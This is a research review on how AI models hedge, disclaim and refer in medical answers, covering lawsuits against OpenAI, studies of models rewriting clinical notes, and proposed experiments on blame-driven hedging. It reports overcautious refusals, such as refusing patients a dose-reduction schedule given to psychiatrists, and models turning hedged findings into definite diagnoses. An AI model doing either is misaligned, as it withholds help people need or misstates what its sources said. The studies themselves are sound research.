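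In October 2024, ChatGPT answered a question about a numb thigh by advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. Winters's lawyers call this a disclaimer, though it is a referral, and allege that such statements became rarer as the conversations grew longer. These are one side's allegations about one user, and neither Sharma's team nor Flathers's can confirm or refute them because both tested single prompts, not months of conversation. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying whether a model that remembers a user gives fewer safety messages.

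The alleged reply hedged with "very likely", but this did not make the reassurance safe. A disclaimer about not being a doctor might not have helped much either. Winters needed to be told to get the groin pain checked at once. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine.

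States have sued as well. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of concealing serious risks. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust.

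OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It also offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In the statement as reported, OpenAI focused on young users and didn't directly answer the charge about medical advice.

These suits may not bring disclaimers back. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting an unsafe product as safe, and "I am not a doctor" is a poor defense if dangerous advice follows it. A company might instead refer more users to professionals, refuse more questions or improve its model's medical training. The low disclaimer rates of 2025 came before the state suits, so they can't show how developers will react.

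### Do disclaimers protect users?

Sharma and colleagues argue that every medical answer from a language model should carry a disclaimer that adapts to the seriousness of the case, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a professional. They warn that people may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's advice, and then delay treatment or treat themselves badly.

One argument that disclaimers mainly serve companies is that when the advice is wrong, the company can say it gave a warning, but the user has still received bad advice. OpenAI's own examples support part of this criticism, since the company rejects replies that give a disclaimer instead of help. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

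Neither Sharma's team nor Flathers's tested how readers respond, and there is little indirect evidence. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements almost as readily as on emphatic ones, so they do seem to take the absence of a warning as confidence. But that experiment varied the wording of the claim and did not add a statement about the speaker. Tax practitioners thought that overuse had made their e-mail disclaimer ineffective, which is a worrying sign for a model that disclaims in 91% of its answers. Winters allegedly received a sensible referral early on and still came to trust the model, which could mean that warnings need repeating or that they don't work.

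A disclaimer on every answer could help readers by making them warier in general, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and readers follow 90% of both kinds. A disclaimer that lowers this to 80% stops them from following two wrong answers and eight right ones. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the disclaimer prevents 20 units of harm and causes 8. If it does only three times as much, the disclaimer prevents 6 and causes 8, so readers would be better off without it. Whether the disclaimer helps therefore depends on how serious the question is and how often the model is wrong. As models improve, the same disclaimer leads people to ignore more right answers for each wrong one they avoid.

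A referral tied to particular symptoms could work better than a disclaimer, because it sends only some readers to a doctor. Researchers could test this by showing people the same right and wrong medical answers with a disclaimer, a specific referral, or neither, and recording what they would do next. The study should include people who have used a chatbot daily for months, since they may no longer notice a warning that works on new users.

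## What models do with hedges in clinical documents

Excess caution is hard to recognize in a model's answer to a patient's question because nobody knows which hedges a careful doctor would have used. But when a model rewrites a doctor's note, researchers can compare its wording with the original. A model that had learned clinicians' caution should keep their hedges and perhaps add some of its own.

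### Summaries of hospital notes

Du and colleagues ran this test on 1,200 documents, which were sections of hospital discharge summaries, sections of radiology reports, or complete pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 items in them, each pairing a medical condition with a cue to how certain the writer was about it. Three models then rewrote every document twice, once as a short handoff summary for the next clinician and once as a plain-language version for the patient.

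One of the source sentences describes a scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The contrast dye was badly timed, so the radiologist could rule out only a large central clot and added that "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". The hedge seems honest, because a poor scan can miss a smaller clot. The program classifies the phrase as "possible", the third of five levels that run from firm denials to conditions the writer only plans to check for.

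The table shows what might happen to this phrase in a summary. The wordings are invented, and the shares are for all items in Gemini 2.5 Flash's handoff summaries.

| Wording in the summary | Category | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of an embolism | Dropped | 50% |
| "Possible pulmonary embolism" | Same certainty | 23% |
| "Pulmonary embolism", in a list of diagnoses | Definite statement | 19% |
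| "Probable pulmonary embolism" | More certain but still hedged | 2.5% |
| "Unclear whether there is an embolism" | More doubtful | 1% |

The published categories don't account for about 5% of the items. A summary has to leave something out, so omitting an item isn't necessarily a mistake. Du and colleagues therefore calculated their main results only for items that the models kept.

| Model and task | Same certainty | Made definite | Same certainty, with stricter instructions |
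|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff | 46% | 38% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b, handoff | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 43% | 48% |

With ordinary prompts, the models made only 1% to 2% of the retained items more doubtful. If they had learned to add caution to medical text, this figure should have been much higher.

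The stricter instructions told the models not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. They also banned new facts and asked for the original level of detail, so the improvement may not come from the warning about hedges alone. The models could usually recognize the cues. Gemini identified the level of certainty correctly in 78% of 500 items and did worst on "possible".

### How many real hedges disappear?

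About a third of the items (3,233 of 9,184) are plain negatives, such as "no pneumonia", rather than hedges. Du and colleagues don't report results for these separately, which makes the headline figures hard to interpret.

Suppose negatives also made up 35% of the items in Gemini's handoff summaries. If the program scored all of them as unchanged, Gemini turned 59% of the real hedges into definite statements. If it scored all of them as "made definite", Gemini did this to only 5% of the real hedges. The program is unlikely to have mis-scored every negative, but it could plausibly have mis-scored some. The paper explains how the program found each condition in the new text, but not how it graded the surrounding wording. If the program searched for the original cues, it would have missed "you do not have pneumonia", because the list of negative cues includes "no" and "denies" but not "do not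 have".

The source labels contain errors too. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 items and found that the program had correctly extracted both the condition and the cue in 82% of them.

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models 800 single sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them containing at least one marker of uncertainty. The models either paraphrased each sentence or simplified it for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. In a check against 129 people, its judgments matched the group's average better than a typical individual's did.

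When paraphrasing sentences that expressed little certainty, most models made 25% to 30% of them more certain. They weakened fewer than 16% of the sentences that expressed high certainty. Four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. Larger versions of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models were not consistently better at paraphrasing these sentences.

The exception was Llama 3.3, which lowered certainty in about 20% of the radiology rewrites and raised it in about 12%. On findings from scientific papers, it lowered and raised certainty about equally often. This result is the most favorable to the idea of inherited caution, because the extra doubt appeared only in the medical text. But it comes from one model, and Belem and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

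The losses look much smaller in longer texts. When the same models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that the judge could match with the original. Most sentences in such a section are probably plain observations with no hedge to lose, while Du and colleagues counted only labeled phrases. Belem and colleagues also did not check the longer comparison against human judgments as rigorously. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the change than for its size.

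Removing a defensive hedge does not improve a report if the model replaces it with a diagnosis. In the invented example of 1,000 reports that say "cannot exclude pneumonia", 76 of the patients have the disease. A model that changed 40% of these phrases to "pneumonia", without regard to the rest of the report, would give 400 patients a diagnosis that only about 30 of them should have.

### A model that hedges more than radiologists

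Some models use more hedges than their human sources. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce chest X-ray reports with written reasoning. To get the model to re-examine parts of the image where it was unsure, they had a language model insert hedges into the reasoning in about two-thirds of roughly 1,900 training examples.

Radiologists used "appears" about 2.0 times per thousand words in the test reports. The model used it 4.3 times after training on the examples, then 8.1 times after reinforcement learning. The corresponding rates for "suggestive of" were 0.5, 2.2 and 4.7. The rewards in reinforcement learning covered format, diagnostic accuracy, coherence and the match between text and image, but none directly counted hedges.

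This shows that a model can learn a few stock hedges from its examples and overuse them, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make hedges rarer. It is weak evidence that models inherit caution from doctors, since Chen and colleagues themselves added many of the hedges to the examples. General chatbots also see few hospital reports in pretraining, and nobody trains them to hedge every doubtful patch of an X-ray.

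### Visit notes that AI drafts

Many clinics now use ambient AI, software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. The edits show whether clinicians find the drafts too cautious or not cautious enough.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with final notes at University of California Health, using 62,811 note sections from two commercial products. It looked mainly at sentences that clinicians had reworded, and searched both the original words and their replacements for hedges. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who ran the trivia game.)

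| Hedges in the reworded text | Sections |
|---|---|
| None before or after | 52,920 |
| Only after the clinician's edit | 4,803 |
| Only before the edit | 3,135 |
| Before and after | 1,953 |

Clinicians added hedges to unhedged wording about one and a half times as often as they removed hedges entirely. When they swapped one listed term for another, they most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times). The reverse change was not among the ten most common swaps.

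However, most of the increase in hedges comes from longer text. The replacements contained 49% more hedges than the words they replaced, but they were about 43% longer. Hedges per thousand words rose from about 29 to 30. In the sections with at least one hedge before or after editing, the rate fell slightly, from about 55 to 53. Clinicians may have needed the extra words to explain their doubts, but the counts don't show that they hedged much more per word than the software did.

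The word list is also broad. Its 536 terms include "or" and "if", and one of its two sources was the list Hanauer and colleagues used. Replacing "or" with "if" counted as a change of hedge and was the second most common swap. The main comparison also leaves out whole sentences that clinicians added or deleted. The added sentences contained 77,981 listed terms, but the researchers didn't compare them with the deleted ones, so the net effect of all the editing is unclear.

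#### Did clinicians hedge to protect themselves?

Zhou and colleagues did not measure liability, such as a clinician's history of lawsuits or fear of them. The differences between specialties don't match the usual ranking of legal risk. Dermatologists' edits moved further toward uncertainty than those of any other specialty, including neurosurgeons and general surgeons, and endocrinologists' edits moved toward certainty.

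Interviews give more direct evidence of motive. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at one of the same university's health systems. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", and called this "medico-legal protection in case it turns out differently". The researchers attribute this view of hedging as risk management to only two participants. Others' reasons had more to do with evidence. A primary care clinician wanted "likely due to" diabetes instead of "due to" because other causes are always possible.

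In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), only 29 of 713 edited passages (4.1%) involved a change in certainty. One clinician changed "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease", wording that radiologists have long complained about. In another note, a clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a blood test for muscle disease came back negative. The first edit could be defensive, while the second clearly follows the evidence. The study used only the text, and we can't tell from it why a clinician made an edit.

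### Why the hedges go missing

Both sets of results suggest that medical subject matter alone doesn't make a model write as cautiously as a clinician. In the rewriting tests, models often removed hedges that clinicians had written. The drafting software didn't reliably add the qualifications clinicians wanted, such as "low suspicion for lupus", without being prompted, and some of those interviewed asked for hedges by default.

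Compression is one possible cause. A list of diagnoses has room for "pulmonary embolism" but not for an explanation that the dye was badly timed. Compression can't be the only cause, because models also raised certainty when they paraphrased single sentences, and Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully account for the change in their experiments. In the test by Du and colleagues, the handoff summaries preserved certainty better than the patient versions did, even though summarizing is the task that calls for compression.

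Instructions to use plain language may lead models to treat hedges as clutter. The poor results for patient versions support this, but the sentence experiment suggests the opposite. Four of the five models changed the certainty of a radiology sentence less often when they simplified it for a patient than when they paraphrased it. Plain language may do more damage in a long document, where the model also chooses what to leave out. The gap in the first test could also be partly a measurement error, if the program missed everyday expressions of doubt such as "we can't be sure".

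Copying may still play a part if models imitate the kind of document they are asked to write. Training data probably contains far more text from health websites for the public than from hospital notes, so a model rewriting a note for a patient may write like a website. Du and colleagues suggest that models leave out hedges because they learned from text that omits them for simplicity. If so, leaving out hedges would also be a learned habit, but one that doesn't come from defensive medicine. Training rewards that favor confident answers could produce the same result, and neither experiment separates the two explanations.

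Visit notes can also lack hedges because their source is speech. A doctor may tell a patient "this is from your diabetes" and write "likely due to diabetes" in the chart. Software working from the recording then has no hedge to remove. But some clinicians said the software also drops hedges they speak aloud. One complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive".

Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by comparing the transcript, draft and signed note from the same visit. The software left out any hedge that is in the transcript but not the draft, and the clinician added any hedge that first appears in the signed note. Zhou and colleagues compared only the draft and the signed note, so they couldn't tell whether a hedge missing from the draft had been left out by the software or never spoken.

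None of this shows how models hedge when they give their own opinions. A model asked to shorten a radiologist's report has to convey the radiologist's judgment. It could make that judgment sound too certain and still be overcautious with a patient who describes chest pain.

### If edited notes become training data

Clinicians' edits could make later systems more cautious than current drafts are. Suppose the software writes "this is not lupus" and a rheumatologist changes it to "low suspicion for lupus" for legal protection. If the vendor trains the next version on the signed note, that version may write "low suspicion" for other doctors' patients. The model would then have learned a defensive habit in post-training, even if its pretraining data included no hospital notes.

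Researchers are working on the technical part of this loop. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies how to use clinicians' edits to improve AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Its labeling instructions separate "global" edits, which most clinicians would make, from "personal" ones that reflect individual taste. A developer who trained only on global edits would avoid one doctor's quirks but keep any defensive phrase that the whole profession uses. Edits can also teach a model to hedge less. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician removes speculative diagnoses that don't belong in a summary. Guo and colleagues likewise recommend "controlled learning from prior edits", mainly to save clinicians from repeating the same corrections.

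Whether hedging would keep growing depends on how clinicians edit. Suppose drafts hedge 20% of diagnoses and clinicians want 30%. After one round of training on signed notes, the drafts reach 30% and the clinicians stop adding hedges. But if clinicians hedge a tenth of the unhedged diagnoses however many the draft already hedges, the share rises to 28% after one round, 35% after two and 42% after three. The second pattern is more likely if hedging has no drawback for the writer and feels safe.

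Other feedback could push notes toward false certainty. A model may read an earlier model's mistake in the patient's record and be affected by it without any retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) gave seven models records that already contained AI-written text. The models' own accounts of a hospital stay were modestly but consistently worse when the record included AI-written summary notes than when it included copied or template text of the same length. They also found evidence that diagnostic overcall in the record, meaning diagnoses that go beyond the evidence, affected the models that read it.

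Repeated rewriting can similarly increase certainty. Belem and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% became more certain than the original. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, 40% were more certain. A real record would rarely go through five paraphrases without a clinician correcting it, so this is more a test of an extreme case than a prediction of what happens in practice.

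*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated the retraining by training language models on real clinical notes, then training each later generation only on notes that models had written. Over five generations, the models became more confident in their own synthetic text and much worse at capturing real medical language. That kind of confidence isn't the same as using fewer hedges, and no clinicians edited the notes between generations, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether defensive edits would accumulate.

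Nobody appears to have observed a model's drafts becoming more defensive in a working hospital after training on clinicians' defensive edits. A vendor could look for this effect by running the model versions from before and after that training on the same recorded visits and counting the hedges in the drafts. Counting the hedges clinicians add would not be enough, because a drop after an update might mean either that the new drafts already contain them or that clinicians have stopped checking.

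## Whether model hedges follow doubt, danger or blame

When a model answers a question itself, researchers have no original wording to compare its hedges with. They can instead vary how unsure the model is, how much a mistake would harm the user, or who would take the blame, and see whether its hedging changes. Honest hedging should depend on doubt and danger, while self-protective hedging should depend on blame. Most experiments so far vary doubt or danger.

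### Hedges and internal confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, readers could learn that "perhaps" meant 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency, without requiring them to match human usage. They prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure.

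To measure how confident a model is when it uses "I think", the researchers start with one answer, such as "I think it was 1912". They ask the model the same question several more times, and another model judges whether each new answer contradicts the first. If two of ten do, the model's confidence in the sentence is 80%. They then average its confidence over all sentences that contain "I think". If three such sentences have confidences of 90%, 70% and 50%, the phrase corresponds to 70% confidence.

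Next, they check the figure on new questions. If the model writes "I think" once with a confidence of 80% and once with 40%, the figure of 70% is off by 10 and 30 points, or 20 on average. In the experiment, the average error was 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and 12 to 29 points on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points on the same dataset to 26 on others, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject would often misread them in another.

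A model can have small errors and still hedge uninformatively. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 8 and 12 points, but its confidence also varied very little from one phrase to another. If a model is about 90% sure whichever phrase it uses, it is consistent, but readers learn nothing from its choice of phrase.

Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but the rankings included unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The presence of a hedge is therefore a better indicator of these models' doubt than the choice between "possibly" and "probably".

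The mismatch looks larger when researchers compare hedges with the truth. In open-ended answers from a few medium-sized models, Terranova and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.49 for verbal hedges. They interpreted each hedge as human readers did and checked whether the answer was correct. Liu and Cohan instead interpreted hedges by each model's own usage and compared them with how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model that repeats the same mistake without hedging therefore scores well on Liu and Cohan's measure but badly on Terranova and colleagues' measure.

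When the prompt doesn't tell a model to hedge, how certain it sounds can be a very weak guide to whether its answer is right. Tao and colleagues measured how often a right answer from GPT-5-mini sounded more certain than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of general questions the figure was 54%, and it rose to 60% when the prompt told the model to hedge if unsure. On a harder set, the same instruction raised it from 76% to 81%. These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they partly reflect refusals rather than words like "probably".

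Doubt affects whether models answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in four models, both internal confidence and stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline a question. The two measures were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so a model's doubt can affect whether it answers even when its stated confidence reflects that doubt poorly.

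The words models use to hedge probably come from human text, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models largely inherit people's ranking of probability words but not their calibration.

Models can also produce empty hesitation on subjects where nobody is likely to sue. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 model-written essays with 150 human ones on subjects such as philosophy, culture and technology policy. "Performed hesitancy", meaning phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any evidence, appeared twice as densely in the models' essays. The prompts had told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may explain much of the difference.

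### Urgency and severity

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis et al., 2026) tested whether models respond to danger. The study used 227 real questions from online medical consultations. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered every question, giving 908 answers.

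GPT-4o then graded the answers on a five-point scale: no caution, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or worsen, advice to see a doctor, and advice to see a doctor urgently. Each answer received the highest grade that applied. About 97% of the answers contained some kind of referral, although a third of the questions described problems that were suitable for self-care or could wait.

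All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. Only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals were for low-urgency questions. Of the 135 answers that contained nothing stronger than conditional advice, only four were for high-urgency questions.

These counts also set a minimum for unselective caution. Even if all the other 131 weaker answers were to low-urgency questions, 177 of the 308 answers to such questions (57%) would still have told the user outright to see a doctor. The true share could be lower, because GPT-4o used the conditional grade less often than the doctors who checked a sample of its grades.

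Referring patients more firmly as urgency rises is honest, though caution learned from people who feared lawsuits could produce the same pattern. Referring someone with a minor complaint can also be honest, since the model can't examine them and a visit may cost little. The dataset also includes a doctor's reply to each question, so researchers could compare the models' referrals with the doctors'. If the models referred far more low-urgency patients than the doctors did, that would be evidence of excess caution, but it wouldn't show the cause.

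Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, found that language models responded to danger in a way that is harder to defend. They asked four models what percentages words such as "rare" and "common" meant, and varied how severe the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded. The table shows how often the models gave no number.

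| Model | All prompts | Severe condition | Anxious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Severity multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Severity can justify a follow-up test at a lower probability of disease, but it doesn't change what "rare" means. European guidelines define a rare side effect as one affecting between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, whether it is a rash or heart failure.

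The models had one good reason to withhold numbers, since theirs were often wrong. When Jackson and colleagues required a number, the average for "rare" was 4.2%, more than 40 times the top of the official range. But that reason applied to every patient, not only anxious ones. Consideration for frightened people may better explain the difference, since answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Patients generally prefer to have the numbers, so this consideration may not have helped them.

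Cerda-Mardini and colleagues isolated the effect of danger better, because their models only had to put a given forecast into words. The same simulated forecasts were about cancer, floods or a severe drug reaction in some prompts, and restaurants or trips to see the northern lights in others. A 15% chance should get the same description in each case, but changing only the subject could affect how well calibrated and how consistent the wording was. The subject mattered less when the prompt supplied the key statistics, which suggests that it influences models' wording more when the numbers are hard to interpret.

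### Do hedges flag wrong answers?

A hedge is useful if it appears where an answer is likely to be wrong. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions. In 45 of the questions, they planted something that doesn't exist, such as an invented bracket system. A careful model should at least express doubt about it. On these questions, the models' hedging ranged from 8.9% of answers for Llama 3.3 to 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

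Allaf and Ozcan point out that their own scoring rules produced most of the gap in serious errors between hedged and unhedged answers. On the questions with invented details, clinically serious errors appeared in 1 of 50 hedged answers and 59 of 175 unhedged ones. Under those rules, describing a made-up treatment protocol counted as a serious error only if the answer contained no hedge.

They therefore repeated the comparison with wrong numbers, such as an incorrect force for moving a tooth, which two orthodontists had judged without regard to hedging. They found nine such errors and excluded two that overlapped with the made-up protocols. Of the remaining seven, one was among the 57 hedged answers (1.8%) and six were among the 443 unhedged ones (1.4%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

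Seven errors are too few to show that hedging is uninformative. If hedges indicate doubt, errors should be more common in hedged answers, as they were in the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues. With six errors among the unhedged answers, the difference would have been statistically significant only if there had been at least about four errors among the hedged ones, a rate of 7%. The test could therefore detect only about a fivefold or larger difference in error rates. The questions were also designed to trap models, so the hedging rates don't apply to ordinary dental advice.

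### Patients, doctors and legal questions

The experiments that come closest to testing the effect of blame vary who is asking. A company takes more legal risk by giving individual advice to a patient than by helping a doctor who will make the decision. If models had learned this difference, they should be more guarded with patients than with doctors.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) draws an explicit parallel with defensive medicine. In one example, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule to reduce the dose, Claude Opus refused in all five answers, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times, so a lack of knowledge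 can't explain the refusals.

Gringras compared 22 pairs of this kind and scored the harm done by missing information from 0 to 4. For the five models, one AI judge scored the harm 0.38 points higher in answers to patients, and another scored it 0.22 points higher. The models were also 13.1 percentage points less likely to give patients essential information that safety training would discourage. Other essential information showed no significant difference, so a general habit of simplifying answers for the public doesn't explain the gap.

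The results for individual models are less reliable. The first judge was a version of Claude Opus, and the second judge's scores showed almost no gap for that model (0.06 points). Gringras also expected models with more safety training to show larger gaps, but the five models didn't follow that order. More importantly for the question of blame, each pair differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail. A psychiatrist can also prescribe more pills and watch for seizures, so the same schedule is safer when a psychiatrist manages it.

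*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses the benchmark to argue that the same generic refusal can have different causes. Comparing a model's responses to a doctor's prompt and a patient's can rule out missing knowledge as the cause, but it can't show whether the model is responding to danger or to blame.

In the study by Flathers and colleagues, models referred patients to professionals more often than they referred clinicians, but they also had more reason to doubt the diagnosis when they answered a patient. The clinician's version of the prompt named the diagnosis in the style of a medical chart, while the patient's described the symptoms in casual, misspelled sentences. For depression, for example, the clinician wrote "moderate major depressive disorder" and the patient wrote about having no energy.

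In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) kept the medical facts the same. They gave three models the records of 67 people with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery, and asked whether to treat it. Both treatment and a rupture can cause harm. A hospital team had reached a definite decision in every case. The table shows how many of the 67 cases each model left without a clear recommendation.

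| Who described the case | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient, neutral tone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient afraid of treatment | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient afraid of leaving it untreated | 7 | 6 | 0 |

All three models always gave a clear recommendation when a clinician described the case. When a neutral patient described it, they failed to do so in only 8 of 201 cases. Claude responded most strongly to a patient's fear of treatment. It switched from recommending treatment to giving no clear recommendation in ten cases, and never switched the other way. It may have been giving weight to the patient's wishes, which is reasonable when the decision is close, or avoiding an unwelcome answer, and neither explanation requires a fear of blame.

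This experiment also shows why researchers should measure hedging words and indecision separately. When patients feared leaving the aneurysm untreated, Gemini gave no clear recommendation in six cases, yet it used only 0.73 hedging words per 100. ChatGPT used 1.03 and gave a clear recommendation every time.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tests whether 23 chatbots dating from 2023 onward refuse to answer legal questions, give substantive legal advice or refer the user to a lawyer or legal aid organization. Early chat models learned to avoid legal advice, but developers have since reconfigured popular ones to refuse less often. The rule that only licensed lawyers may give such advice is much older than chatbots, so a change in that rule is an unlikely cause. Developers' choices are a more plausible explanation, as they are for medical disclaimers.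 The audit compares chatbots but doesn't vary who would be responsible for a bad answer.

### Penalties for the model

Another approach is to vary the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this and let models abstain. The heavier the penalty, the surer a model should be before it answers. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which was appropriate because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they kept answering when they should have abstained, which pushed their average score on very difficult questions below zero.

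These models didn't answer more cautiously even when the prompt included a points penalty. This is evidence against a general motive to avoid penalties, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models copy caution from human writing. Radiology reports and corporate warnings don't mention lost points, so a points penalty is unlikely to make a model imitate them. A prompt about lawsuits might have more effect because it resembles the writing of people who worry about being sued.

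*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt encouraged caution, and wrote shorter, riskier answers when the prompt encouraged competence. A model that hedges after a request for caution may be following instructions, so a test of whether blame affects hedging has to mention responsibility without asking for caution.

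### An experiment that isolates blame

None of these experiments varies only who will be held responsible. An experiment that does is hard to find for either medical or legal questions, though one may exist.

A simple experiment could be based on the military hospitals. One prompt would describe a patient's X-ray and symptoms, state that a doctor will examine the patient the next morning, and end with "The hospital that runs this chatbot can be sued over this answer". A second prompt would change "can" to "cannot" and leave everything else the same, including the danger to the patient.

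Both prompts mention lawsuits, so a difference in hedging can't come from a legal word appearing in only one of them. To check that "can be sued" doesn't also make the case seem more serious, researchers could ask the model for a plain diagnosis many times under each prompt, then compare how often the answers agree and the probability of disease they imply. They could also add a pair of prompts, one saying that the hospital can be sued over its parking fees and the other that it cannot. If that changed the hedging too, the model would be reacting to talk of lawsuits, not to responsibility for its answer.

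Other versions could test other kinds of exposure:

- A lawyer will read the answer next year, either in a dispute over the advice or in a study of punctuation.
- Legal responsibility lies either with the chatbot's developer or with a licensed doctor, who in both cases will not see the answer before the patient does. If the doctor checked it first, the patient would also be safer.
- A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the advice service either can or cannot be sued over its answer.

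Under the invented costs for pneumonia, hedging serves only the author when the risk is between 1% and 10%, so these cases are the most revealing. Researchers should count hedges, disclaimers and referrals separately.

| What happens when the hospital can be sued | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More hedges, same internal confidence | Hedging depends on the speaker's exposure |
| More hedges, lower internal confidence | The prompt may have made the model less sure |
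| More disclaimers or referrals, same hedges | Exposure affects the added statements but not the claims |
| More hedges, and the parking prompts have the same effect | The model reacts to legal language |
| No change | The model doesn't adjust to stated exposure |

The first result would be the best evidence so far of self-protective hedging, but it wouldn't show where the habit came from. The last result wouldn't rule out caution inherited from human writing. A model that had learned "cannot exclude" from radiologists afraid of being sued might use it for every patient, whether or not anyone could sue. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the model hedges even when the risk is too low to justify the burden on the patient.

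The experiment could be fairly small. If a model hedged in 30% of its answers when nobody could sue, about 1,400 independent answers under each prompt would usually be enough to detect a rise to 35%. Flathers and colleagues collected more than ten times the total required for both prompts. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, so it would be better to use many cases than to repeat a few.

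### Training models with and without defensive text

To test whether the habit comes from the training corpus, researchers need to change the corpus. They could write a large set of artificial X-ray reports, each with a known risk of pneumonia, and set half of them in hospitals that patients can sue. They would make three versions that differ only in their hedges. In the honest version, authors hedge when the risk is above 10%. In the defensive version, authors at hospitals that can be sued hedge when the risk is above 1%, and the others hedge when it is above 10%. The scattered version has as many extra hedges as the defensive one, but spreads them at random over both kinds of hospital.

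Models that learned each pattern perfectly would hedge as follows for a patient with a 4% risk.

| Training reports | Hospital can be sued | Hospital cannot be sued |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 0% |
| Defensive | 100% | 0% |
| Scattered | 50% | 50% |

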